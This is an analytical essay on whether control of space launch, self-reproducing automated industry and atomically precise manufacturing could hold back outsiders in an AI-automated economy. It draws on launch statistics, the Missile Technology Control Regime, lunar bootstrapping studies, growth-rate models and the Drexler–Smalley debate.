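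Ordinary growth in AI computing makes the signal harder to see each year. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, in two and a half years a 1 GW site will be an eighth the size of the largest.

Automated industry could make the rest of the economy grow almost as fast. In an interview with Forethought, the physicist Damon Binder estimated that a self-replicating economy could double about once a year if labour were free. If energy use grew at that rate, it would be about 1,000 times today's level after ten years. Most of the industry would have to be in space by then, because on Earth its heat would equal about a sixth of the sunlight the planet absorbs. Accelerating a 1,000-tonne ship to 10 per cent of light speed would take between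 six and seven hours of the world's energy supply, instead of nine months at today's level. If monitors could not account for a tenth of the supply, that tenth would be enough to launch such a ship about every three days.

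## Heavy launch and access to space

Anything bound for the Moon, the asteroids or another star has to leave Earth first, however little energy it uses afterwards. At present that takes a rocket, and one American company launches most of what the world sends into space. Launch therefore looks like a strong chokepoint, but its holders would have to control it almost without error, because about a week of the world's current launches might be enough to start an industry in space.

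### Why leaving Earth is hard

A spacecraft stays in low orbit by moving sideways at nearly 8 km a second. On the way up the rocket also has to overcome gravity and air resistance, so in total it needs to be able to change its speed by about 9.4 km a second. The rocket equation gives the cost in propellant:

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = e^{\Delta v / v_e} = e^{9.4/3.4} \approx 16$$

Here $m_0$ is the mass at lift-off, $m_1$ is the mass once the propellant is used up, $\Delta v$ is the total change in speed, and $v_e$ is the exhaust speed, about 3.4 km a second for a good methane engine. Each tonne that reaches orbit, including tanks and engines, requires about 16 tonnes at lift-off. Rockets improve on this by dropping empty stages, but the cargo is still only a few per cent of the lift-off mass. The Long March 2E, a Chinese rocket of the early 1990s, weighed 460 tonnes and could put 9.5 tonnes into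 low orbit.

Leaving the Moon requires a speed of only about 2.4 km a second, which brings the ratio down to about 2. A craft already in orbit can also use engines that push gently for months, whereas a rocket leaving Earth has to burn hundreds of tonnes of propellant in about ten minutes. Early-warning satellites can detect that burn, so a secret launch is close to impossible, although hiding the payload is much easier.

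### Who can launch

The consulting firm BryceTech counted 325 orbital launch attempts in 2025. According to its *Global Orbital Space Launches*, they carried about 2,712 tonnes of spacecraft, of which SpaceX launched about 2,225.

| Share of the world total | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft mass launched by SpaceX | 82% | 67% (April–June) |
| Launches by American organisations | 59% | 58% (April–June) |
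| Launches by Chinese organisations | 29% | 32% (April–June) |
| Mass of American satellites | 85% | 85% (part of the year) |
| Mass of Chinese satellites | about 10% | 10% (part of the year) |
| Mass of Russian satellites | about 2% | 3% (part of the year) |

The quarterly figures also come from BryceTech. The last three rows use counts by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, which appear in *Satellite statistics* on Jonathan's Space Pages and, for China and Russia in 2025, in Aviation Week. McDowell seems to sort satellites by their owner's country, so an American satellite launched on a European rocket would count as American.

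SpaceX's 67 per cent is far below the share its chief executive, Elon Musk, forecast in 2025, though one quarter is too short to show a trend. Asianet Newsable quotes him as saying the company might carry as much as 98 per cent of all mass to orbit in 2027. Five American companies and NASA conducted launches between April and June 2026, although CSET's *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market* describes the technically viable American alternatives to SpaceX as a small group.

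SpaceX's share of launches is a poor measure of how much others depend on it. According to Via Satellite's *BryceTech Report Shows SpaceX Accounted for 50% of Launches in 2025* (2026), 122 of the company's launches in 2025, or 74 per cent, were for Starlink, its own internet satellites. SpaceX would therefore lose only part of its business if it refused foreign customers. But China and Russia, the outsiders most likely to defy a ban, mostly use their own rockets.

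Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Israel and Iran also attempted orbital launches in 2025, as did start-ups in Germany and Australia, whose rockets failed. Launch tonnage is concentrated, but a ban would need the consent of at least eight governments besides the American one. Most of them already have access to domestic rockets that can reach orbit, so they would need no time to develop a replacement for foreign launch services.

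### Reusable rockets

Launch capacity is about to grow. SpaceX designed Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, to carry about 100 tonnes to low orbit and return both stages for reuse. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released 26 Starlink satellites. Boyle (2026) reports in *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* that one of the booster's 33 engines and one of the upper stage's six shut down early.

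On the next flight, in November, Starship released another 26 satellites and spent most of a day in orbit. The launch tower's mechanical arms then caught the upper stage for the first time (Xinhua, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower*, 2026). The booster came down in the sea. SpaceX had caught three boosters of an earlier version and reused two, but had not yet recovered one of the current version (Dinner, *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*, 2026). Each Starship load adds as much data capacity to Starlink as ten launches of the company's smaller Falcon 9.

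China recovered its first orbital booster on 10 July 2026, when a Long March 10B came down into a net at sea on the rocket's first flight. Only SpaceX and Blue Origin had developed such rockets before, according to Billings's *China's long march to reusable rocketry hits another milestone* (2026). In August the private company LandSpace landed a Zhuque-3 booster on legs in Gansu province, according to Xinhua's *China launches Zhuque-3, achieving its first rocket recovery on land* (2026). All nine of the booster's engines have since passed ground tests, but no Chinese company had reflown a recovered orbital booster by late November, according to Chu's *All 9 recovered engines from China's Zhuque-3 reusable rocket pass acceptance tests* (2026).

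The OECD dates SpaceX's first booster recovery to 2015 and counts more than 600 Falcon 9 recoveries by early 2026. China is thus about 11 years behind SpaceX on the first landing and further behind on routine reuse. The delay has limited how much and how cheaply China can launch, but it has not kept China out of space.

### The Missile Technology Control Regime

Governments have restricted access to rocket technology for almost 40 years, though their aim was to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Five Western governments began talks on this in 1983. Canada and Japan joined them, and according to NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear security, the seven announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) on 16 April 1987. The regime now has 35 members.

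The strictest rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) cover rockets that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. Its founders took 500 kg as the minimum weight of a simple nuclear warhead and 300 km as the shortest useful range for a strategic strike. Members should almost never export such rockets or their main parts, and should never export the factories to make them. The rules also cover space launchers, because the MTCR considers their technology "virtually identical" to that of ballistic missiles. In the guidelines, members state that they do not mean to impede national space programmes.

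The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is not a treaty. Each member decides on its own exports, and no member can veto another's. The regime itself has no penalties, although American law provides for sanctions. China applied to join in 2004, but the members turned it down because they believed Chinese organisations were still helping countries such as North Korea. China, the second-largest launching country, is therefore outside the regime, though it has promised to follow the guidelines.

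The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* lists the regime's successes. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq abandoned Condor II, a ballistic missile they were developing together. Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan shelved or ended missile or launcher programmes. Iran, India, North Korea and Pakistan continued their programmes and now both buy and sell missile technology.

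Four more countries have reached orbit with their own rockets since the regime began: Israel in 1988, Iran in 2009, North Korea in 2012 and South Korea in 2022. South Korea had agreed in 1979 to limit its missiles to a range of 180 km. The United States later let it raise the limit to 300 km and then, in 2012, to 800 km. South Korea had kept to the old limit at least as much because of its alliance with the United States as because it lacked the technology, and much the same was true of its restraint over plutonium.

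India's experience shows the effect of denial more clearly. In 1991 a Soviet agency agreed to sell India engines that burn liquid hydrogen, along with the technology to build them. The United States objected under the MTCR and imposed sanctions, and in 1993 Russia withdrew the technology but still sold some finished engines. India first reached orbit with a hydrogen engine of its own in January 2014. Denial had delayed India by about 20 years on this one difficult component, but India kept launching satellites with other engines throughout.

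The MTCR is an imperfect test, since its members never tried to keep anyone out of space. A regime built for that purpose would have stricter rules but also meet more resistance, because many more countries want satellites than want long-range missiles. Monitoring has gone better. The 143 countries that had joined the Hague Code of Conduct by 2021 promise to give notice of launches and to exchange information on their rocket programmes each year, though the code, like the MTCR, is voluntary.

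### How much has to get through

Holders who wanted to prevent a rush into space would have to stop any cargo that could grow into an industry without further help from Earth, but not every satellite. How strict they must be depends on the size of the smallest cargo that could grow this way.

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016; first appeared in 2013) models how to start an industry on the Moon. The plan is to send a small set of good machines, rather than the complete factory of most earlier plans, and use them to make cruder machines from lunar soil and ice. Each generation of machines improves on the last, and after about six the industry can make everything it needs, including computer chips. The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes five excavators, eight 3D printers, a metal refinery and three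 humanoid robots.

The total that has to land on the Moon is 12 tonnes if the industry grows slowly at first, 41 tonnes if it grows as fast as it can, and 83 tonnes if it grows fast but the robots work at a third of the expected speed. A NASA study in 1980 had assumed a factory of 100 tonnes. Landing 1 kg near the Moon's poles takes about 4 kg in low Earth orbit, mostly propellant. At the launch rates of 2025, sending up each seed would take this long:

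| Seed | Mass landed | Mass in low orbit | Whole world | China alone | Russia alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | 12 t | 48 t | 6 days | 7 weeks | 9 months |
| Fast growth | 41 t | 164 t | 3 weeks | 6 months | 2.4 years |
| Fast growth, slow robots | 83 t | 332 t | 6 weeks | 1 year | 5 years |
| NASA's factory of 1980 | 100 t | 400 t | 8 weeks | 14 months | 6 years |

A single Starship could lift the smallest seed using half its capacity. Heavy rockets aren't necessary, though, because the heaviest item in the first set, a 2-tonne power station, requires 8 tonnes in low orbit, and the Long March 2E could lift more than that in 1990. The plan allows about 20 years for the landings, so the smallest seed needs an average of 2.4 tonnes in low orbit a year, less than a thousandth of what the world launched in 2025.

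Launch costs would not stop a rich outsider either. Putting the smallest seed into low orbit would cost about $500 million at $10,000 per kilogram, the price Metzger and colleagues took as typical. Developing and operating the machines would cost far more. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that a lunar industry and a small crewed outpost would together take less than 30 per cent of the combined civil space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station.

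These masses are probably too low. Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough, and nobody has run one of these machines on the Moon for years without repair. They assumed printers that make 0.5 kg of parts an hour, while commercial machines of the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At the lower speed, each generation could take ten years. But even if the smallest seed had to be ten times heavier, the world could launch it in about nine weeks and China in about 17 months.

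Control of launch would still provide some leverage after the first landing, because a young lunar industry would import its electronics. Electronics make up about 5 per cent of the first set's mass. In the fast case the industry reaches 40,000 tonnes, so at the same proportion it would import 2,000 tonnes of electronics. Delivering them would require launching 8,000 tonnes to low orbit, about three times what the world launched in 2025. If those who control launch discovered an unauthorised factory, they could cut off its supply of electronics, as long as it could not yet make its own and its owner had no rockets. This leverage would weaken as the factory became able to make everything except the chips, which weigh very little.

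Once the lunar industry could also make its own chips, events at Earth's launch sites would no longer affect it, and it could expand without Earth's rockets. Metzger and colleagues describe a fleet of six ships taking 72 tonnes of machinery to Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt. The ships would need about 1,400 tonnes of propellant, less than 3 per cent of the liquids and gases the lunar industry would have produced by then.

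The holders would thus have to succeed every time. For a 90 per cent chance that no seed gets through in 1,000 years, the risk in any one year would have to stay below about 1 in 9,500. With 325 launches a year, inspectors could miss a seed on only one launch in about three million. The nuclear treaty survived North Korea's bomb, but launch control could not recover from one self-sufficient factory unless somebody went and destroyed it.

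### Control from orbit

Everett Dolman, an American military strategist, proposed holding the chokepoint by force. In *Astropolitik* (2002), Dolman applied to space the old geopolitical idea that whoever holds certain places, such as straits and canals, can control movement through a much larger area. Dolman considered low orbit the most important such place in space because everything leaving Earth passes through it. "Who controls low-Earth orbit controls near-Earth space," Dolman wrote, and whoever controls near-Earth space dominates the Earth and decides humanity's future.

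Dolman wanted the United States to be that power. Under his plan, it would withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids countries to claim territory in space, and put weapons in low orbit that could stop any rival from launching. Other countries could still use space for trade and science on American terms. Dolman expected states to compete for space regardless of anyone's wishes, and thought a liberal democracy would be the least dangerous winner.

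A satellite blockade would work against outsiders who have their own rockets, which refusing to sell launches does not. It would take a great many satellites, because each one passes over a given launch site for only a few minutes at a time. That is less of an obstacle than in 2002, since SpaceX alone now has more than 11,000 satellites in low orbit. The harder problem is that the United States, Russia, China and India have shown that they can destroy satellites from the ground, and a country whose rockets came under attack would have strong reason to do so. A blockade would therefore be harder to impose on China than on countries that couldn't fight back.

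Daniel Deudney's *Dark Skies* (2020) treats a plan like Dolman's as one of the main dangers of going into space. Deudney argues that the most important space technology so far is the ballistic missile, which made nuclear war faster and more likely. In his view, military control of orbit could produce a world government that nobody on the ground could resist, and technology for steering asteroids away from Earth could also be used to steer them towards it. He therefore argues that humanity should give up large-scale colonisation and orbital weapons for the foreseeable future, while keeping the satellites that serve science and help to protect the Earth.

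The restraint Deudney proposes binds every country, including the strongest, and depends on agreements between states that check one another. It offers no obvious way to deal with a government that refuses to join. Dolman's proposal in *Astropolitik* does, but it contains nothing that would restrain the United States.

### If the holder goes first

A country that dominated launch would have a strong motive to use that advantage to claim resources in space. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world, imagines a country that produces 90 per cent of the world's output because its technology is far ahead. Technology has limits, so the others would eventually catch up. If the leader claimed the resources of the solar system before then, its lead would become permanent, because rivals that matched its technology would still lack the sunlight it had claimed.

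Davidson is less sure that going early would win a country a share of space larger than its share of world output, especially if others saw this coming and tried to prevent it. The leader might still succeed by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty, or because being first brings some special advantage, but Davidson leaves the question open. Metzger and colleagues are more confident, and warn that the first country to control a robotic industry in space would have a "perpetual lead".

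The launch figures partly support both views. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output but owns 85 per cent of the satellite mass launched in 2025, so countries' starting positions in a race would not match their shares of output. But China could launch the smallest seed in seven weeks. If both industries then tripled in size every year, as Metzger and colleagues suppose, a one-year head start would make the leader's industry three times as large as the latecomer's. A two-year head start would make it nine times as large, though the latecomer would still have a tenth of the total.

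To take everything, the leader would have to keep its rivals on the ground while its own machines spread. A launch ban that applied only to outsiders would keep those rivals on the ground, and so help bring about the irreversible act it was meant to prevent.

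## Factories that build factories

A lunar factory that could make all its own machines would no longer depend on Earth's rockets, and a similar factory on Earth could free its owner from most other chokepoints. A self-reproducing industry is a set of automated factories that can together build copies of all their own machines, so no single robot has to copy itself. One factory might make motors, another bearings and a third computer chips, and together they would make the equipment for three more factories.

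Human industry worldwide already reproduces itself this way, with people doing the work, but no single country has a complete set. How long a chokepoint lasts therefore depends on how much of the set an outsider could make at home and how fast that part would grow.

### Closure and vitamins

Closure is the share of its own parts that such an industry can make without imports. Engineers call the parts it has to import "vitamins", after the substances that the body needs in small amounts but can't make.

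Hobbyists' 3D printers show the pattern on a small scale. The RepRap project designs printers that print many of their own parts. Parts they can't print are called "vitamins", and RepRap's web page *Vitamin* lists bolts, motors, power supplies and standard chips among them. According to *Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine*, the first RepRap could make 67 per cent of its own parts in the near future, and 94 per cent with three new printing tools. Its motors and some of its electronics would remain vitamins for much longer.

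In a self-reproducing economy, a chokepoint resource is a "vitamin", something the factories need but cannot make themselves. Suppose vitamins make up 5 per cent of the mass of an outsider's industry and the holders let through 100 tonnes of them a year. The industry can then add at most 2,000 tonnes of machinery a year, however fast its factories could otherwise copy themselves. If the outsider learns to make most of the vitamins, and those it still has to import come to only 0.1 per cent of the mass, the same 100 tonnes supports 100,000 tonnes of machinery a year.

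A complete embargo still stops growth at any closure below 100 per cent, and existing machines gradually fail as their imported parts wear out. But the embargo gets harder to enforce as closure rises, because a small stockpile or a few smuggled crates can keep the industry growing for years.

The last vitamins are hard to get rid of because every machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own. If each part on the list requires an average of $m$ new ones, the full list is longer than the original by a factor of

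$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

At $m = 0.5$ the list doubles, and at $m = 0.9$ it becomes ten times as long. At 1 or above it never ends, and full closure is impossible.

### NASA's lunar factory

That condition comes from *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), part of a 1980 NASA study. In the study's design, a 100-tonne seed lands on the Moon and spends a year unpacking. Robots melt lunar soil into paving slabs, dig up more soil around the edge and carry it to a chemical plant that extracts the useful elements. Other machines turn these into parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells.

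The factory then makes 100 tonnes of its own machinery a year. If every factory builds one copy of itself a year, the time in years until there are $N$ factories is

$$T = 1 + \log_2 N$$

After 18 years there would be about 131,000 factories, producing 13 million tonnes a year. The team also considered having all the machines work together on each new copy, so that new equipment would start contributing sooner. This would shorten the doubling time from twelve months to about eight. Output after 18 years would then be close to 4 billion tonnes a year, which the team thought was roughly what all human industry produced.

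Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90 to 96 per cent closure was possible. The remaining parts, or vitamins, were mostly light and hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains that the NASA team, which had included Robert Freitas, aimed for 100 per cent closure in materials, parts and energy. The team's design avoided exotic elements and included a 7-tonne plant for making chips, although people or computers on Earth might still have to control the factory.

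The design is weak evidence about speed, because the team assumed the one-year copying time. The team also admitted that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be. The chip plant is probably the least convincing part. A single EUV machine weighs more than the whole seed, so a 7-tonne plant would presumably make much simpler chips. Nobody has built anything close to the full design. The engineer Alex Ellery writes that self-replication has "thus far eluded" attempts to engineer it, and considers physical closure the most important constraint.

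### How fast robots could double

The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate that the number of robots able to build more robots could initially double in about a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it.

Davidson and Hadshar first estimate how quickly factories produce their own value. American manufacturers add value each year equal to a little under half the value of their physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect running factories day and night to more than offset the cost of labour, and better management by AI to shorten the doubling time further.

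The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A robot that worked around the clock and matched a very productive person might do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in about five months. But the price of a robot today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, and doubling the number of robots would require new factories. Including the cost of those factories raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour in design and management lowers it to about one year. The analysis, a self-described rough research note, gives this method less weight.

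Growth should then speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, based on cost trends in other industries. They use biology to estimate the eventual limit, suggesting that very advanced machines might double in number in days or weeks because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These examples show that physics allows something complicated to reproduce that fast, but not that anything able to build a chip factory could.

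### Binder's growth rate

Damon Binder's estimate of about one doubling a year uses much more detailed data. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, revised in May 2026, starts from US government tables of what each of 398 sectors buys from the others. Binder adds each sector's buildings and equipment, then assumes that robots and AI replace every worker and that production methods stay as they are today.

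The result is the von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann. It is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if nobody consumes anything. Industries use up part of their output as materials and part to replace worn-out equipment, and everything left over becomes new equipment. Growth is fastest when the economy makes each good in exactly the proportion that further growth requires. In symbols,

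$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

Here $x$ lists the output of every sector. For each dollar of output, $A$ gives the materials used up, $D$ the replacement of worn-out equipment, and $B$ the stock of equipment needed. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of $g$ for which the equation has a solution with every output positive.

With only one good, the equation reduces to $g = (1 - A - D)/B$. Suppose a dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of replacement equipment, and takes 75 cents' worth of equipment to produce. Then $g$ is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6 a year, and the economy doubles in $\ln 2/0.6$ years, or about 14 months.

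Binder's growth rates for the real economy imply these doubling times, with each row adding to the one above:

| What the estimate includes | Plants staffed around the clock | Every machine running every hour |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Construction delays | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
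| People consuming part of the output | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Poorer ores would slow growth only slightly. Binder estimates that copper and nickel mines might need two or three times as much equipment per tonne after several doublings, but this and similar changes at other mines would lower the growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Iron is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. The construction delays in the table average six months for buildings and one month for equipment.

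Energy is a bigger problem. Oil would run short after roughly one doubling of the economy's physical capital. If the economy ran entirely on solar panels and four-hour batteries at the prices expected for 2030, it would grow at a rate of 0.45 a year, so it would double in about 18 months, not counting construction delays. The headline doubling time of roughly a year therefore depends on burning a lot of fossil fuel or on cheaper clean power.

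Better methods could shorten the doubling time. In later work, Binder left out offices and other things that only human workers need, and allowed cheaper, shorter-lived machines and some older production methods that use more labour and less equipment. These changes cut the estimated doubling time to between four and eight months. Binder also found that a solar power system designed to copy itself quickly might double in ten days to a month, but thought that robots and chips could take longer.

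Estimates for other rich countries are similar. Assuming free labour, they range from about one year in France to 1.8 years in Germany, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures Binder considers unreliable. An outsider could therefore grow this fast without an economy like America's, as long as it had access to the same range of machines.

### Starting from today's economy

No economy today makes goods in the right proportions for such growth. Machinery is about 1 per cent of American output but would be 17 per cent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. The shift takes time because the machine tools needed to make more machine tools are scarce.

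In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that electricity generation would double about four years after full automation became possible, and again two years later. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. These estimates come from a model that uses 71 broader sectors, because the more detailed version takes too long to solve.

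An outsider could start with far less than its whole economy. In a simpler calculation by Binder, a country that puts 13 per cent of its output each year into an autonomous industry doubles its total output in about five years. If it invests only 0.1 per cent, doubling takes about twelve years. The delay is only seven years because most of the industry's growth comes from what it builds itself.

### A formula for replacement time

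The replacement time for a chokepoint input is roughly

$$T = L + d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{N}{S}\right)$$

where $L$ is the time needed to learn the technique, $d$ is the doubling time, $N$ is the capacity the outsider needs and $S$ is the capacity it starts with. NASA's formula is a special case, with one year to set up, a doubling time of one year and a single factory at the start.

| Doubling time | Growth term if $S$ is 1% of $N$ | Growth term if $S$ is 0.01% of $N$ |
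|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 13 years | 27 years |
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 13 years |
| 1 week | 6.6 weeks | 13 weeks |

A chokepoint that depends on the size of the holders' industry would last about a decade at the slower growth rates and hardly any time at the fastest. Cutting the outsider's starting capacity to a hundredth would extend this by only 6.6 doubling times.

If growth speeds up as Davidson and Hadshar expect, the table overstates the delay. An outsider starting from 1 per cent with a one-year doubling time would need about 5.8 years if the growth rate doubled after every five doublings of capacity, and two years if it doubled after every doubling.

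The capacity needed may also be falling. For AI chips, the slowest rate of decline in the estimates Barnett cites is a factor of three a year. At that rate, an outsider that starts with 1 per cent of the capacity it needs and doubles its capacity every year would catch up in about 2.6 years, instead of the 6.6 it would take if the requirement stayed fixed.

None of this growth helps with a machine that the outsider doesn't know how to build. If $L$ is ten years, shortening the doubling time from a year to a week cuts the total from 16.6 years to a little over ten. If the outsider expands its other industries while it learns, it can build many plants at once when it succeeds, and the total is then not much more than $L$ even at moderate growth rates.

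### Would chips hold everything back?

Advanced chips are the most likely vitamin, because every robot and every AI worker would need computing power. A commenter on Binder's post wrote that doubling the production of cutting-edge chips every year might be the hardest part of doubling physical capital, but still expected fairly fast growth. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs. If chip factories take a long time to build, the economy can compensate by having more of them.

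The reader doubted that extra spending could make such a complicated industry grow so fast. The shortage might appear at the fourth doubling even if the first went smoothly. Binder was sceptical but acknowledged that the model could have missed a bottleneck inside one of its larger sectors.

Binder's estimate of the doubling time holds up well against higher costs. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, the doubling time in plants staffed around the clock rises only from 0.9 to 1.5 years. But a higher price is a poor way to represent a machine that a country can't buy or build. The model also has no foreign trade and makes every American production method available, so in effect it assumes 100 per cent closure. It estimates $d$ for an industry that already has the know-how to make everything, and leaves out $L$.

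Another reader suggested that it might be hard to scale up production of cutting-edge chips but not of older types. This matters for an outsider, because a robot economy might get by with mediocre chips. Binder estimates that one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips could replace about 130 workers. The 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 could then replace about 14 million workers, if the necessary AI existed. These figures depend on Carlsmith's estimate of the human brain's computing power, which is uncertain by a factor of about a hundred in either direction. If robots needed a hundred times as much computing, the same chips would replace only about 140,000 workers, though that might still be enough to start an autonomous industry.

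Davidson addresses the broader objection that no country is self-sufficient with an example in which the United States produces more than half of the world's output after AGI and then stops trading. If every country's output falls by two-thirds, the United States still has more than half of the total and can outgrow the rest. Its economy would need to double about 1.6 times to recover, which would take about 19 months if it doubled every year. The United States could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to leave in order to negotiate better terms.

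This answer works much better for a dominant economy than for the typical outsider, which would be far smaller than the coalition denying it chips. The threefold loss is also an assumption, and machines that need an irreplaceable part would stop altogether once the stockpile ran out.

One commenter on Davidson's essay thought that a company with far better AI than anyone else could get around ASML in less than six months by hacking it, buying it, bribing its staff or hiring its suppliers. Davidson replied that ASML keeps important knowledge in people's heads and on offline computers, and that going directly to ASML's suppliers would take the company many months. Both were guessing about AI far more capable than today's, but both estimated the delay in months, while China has had no legal access to EUV machines since 2019 and still can't make chips with its own.

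### What could keep the replacement time long

AI may shorten $L$ less than it shortens the time needed for design. ASML learned much of what it knows by running its machines, and faster thinking doesn't speed up the printing of a wafer. Davidson and Hadshar expect progress in some technologies to wait for the industrial expansion, because it depends on equipment for experiments. But an outsider with a large automated industry can run many experiments at once, so fast growth could then shorten $L$ as well.

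The robots are also unproven. According to Binder, today's systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which is far from building and repairing a chemical plant without help. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, and that people have used remotely operated machines for skilled work since the 1940s. Those machines show that the hardware can do some difficult jobs, but not that it can do every job in a supply chain reliably enough for the chain to run without people.

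Production could still grow a great deal if a few jobs needed people. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That is a little over four doublings, so an outsider starting at 1 per cent of the capacity it needs would reach 20 per cent. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that such growth was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. This seems fair, since the calculation assumes that the work has already been automated.

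The holders might grow just as fast as the outsider. With a doubling time of one year, a two-year head start gives them four times the outsider's production indefinitely. This would help them in a war or a race for territory and let them field far more inspectors. But as with chips, a lead doesn't keep the outsider below a fixed level. If 1,000 machines are enough for the forbidden project, the outsider gets its thousandth machine on the same day whether the holders have 4,000 or 4 million.

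The holders could instead try to stop anyone from building a self-reproducing industry. Binder doubts such a ban would last. Even if the United States and China agreed to it, they would have to keep robots and the necessary AI out of every other country, and any country that defected could become vastly richer within a few years. The early stages might be easier to control, since an outsider's first automated factories would probably contain many foreign machines and chips.

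A holder could also sell outsiders automated factories that are deliberately incomplete. The NASA team noted that a factory could make all its own parts and still depend on instructions from outside. The holder could sell such factories for ordinary production and stop sending instructions if the buyer broke the rules, or it could leave out one essential part and supply that separately. The buyer would get most of the benefits of automation and have less reason to develop its own. But the arrangement would last only until the buyer learned to write the instructions or make the missing part.

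## Atomically precise manufacturing and general-purpose fabrication

Atomically precise manufacturing means building objects under programmed control, with each atom in a specified place. Its advocates expect one kind of factory to make almost anything, including more factories, mostly out of carbon and other common elements. Conventional automated factories need thousands of different parts, so holders of chokepoint resources can usually find one that an outsider can't make. Atomically precise manufacturing would leave them far fewer to choose from. Nobody has built an atomically precise factory or any of its main parts, and the largest carbon pattern made in the closest experiments contains 18 atoms.

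### Drexler's proposal

The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea in two books. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined "assemblers", tiny devices that could copy themselves and build things molecule by molecule. He hoped they would open up the solar system, but warned that they could threaten life on Earth. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he described machines fixed in place inside a factory and worked out the physics in much more detail. Open Philanthropy (2015) stresses that the two books describe different capabilities, and notes that "nanotechnology" now often refers to largely unrelated work in materials science.

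In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random. Drexler's factory would hold a reactive molecule on the end of a tool and press it against a chosen spot, so that a bond forms there. This is called mechanosynthesis. Conveyors would bring fresh molecules to the tools. Larger machines would join the resulting specks into blocks, the blocks into parts, and the parts into a product big enough to pick up. Computers would run the whole sequence, as on an ordinary assembly line.

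Small machines work fast because their parts travel shorter distances. An arm a million times shorter than a factory robot's, moving at the same speed, finishes each motion in a millionth of the time. If such an arm consists of five million atoms and adds two atoms to the product a million times a second, it handles its own mass in two and a half seconds. The rest of the factory would take far longer to build, but this speed is why people expect very fast copying. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) credits *Nanosystems* with the claim that a tabletop factory could duplicate itself in an hour.

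The factory would also come close to full closure, because it would be made of the same materials it works with. Freitas and Merkle contrast it with a chip plant, which can't make another chip plant and gets more expensive with each generation. Forethought puts nanotechnology last in its three stages of industrial growth, after AI-directed human labour and robot factories, but says AI might develop it sooner.

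### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that assemblers were physically impossible for two reasons. A machine that controlled every atom in a reaction would need many "fingers", which would be too fat to fit into the space because they are themselves made of atoms. The fingers would also be sticky, so an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

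*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters between the two. Drexler replied that none of his proposals used fingers to manipulate individual atoms. His assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines of living cells, also do precise chemistry without fingers.

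Smalley then raised a better objection, that enzymes work in water and nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. A machine that worked without water would need some new chemistry that nobody had described. Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

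Drexler thought holding the molecules in position would prevent most unwanted reactions, since molecules that never meet can't react. If a reaction still went wrong, the designer could change the position, the molecule or the neighbouring atoms, or choose a different product. Smalley considered this an evasion, because Drexler had not shown that enough reactions would work.

Smalley's first objection fails against the design in *Nanosystems*. His second was about how long the list is, and in 2003 neither side had the experimental results to answer that question.

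The US National Research Council reached much the same view three years later, after Congress asked for a study of molecular self-assembly. In *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), its committee accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science, but said nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency that such factories would eventually reach. Calculating that a structure would be stable doesn't show how to build it, and the tools needed to build these structures did not exist.

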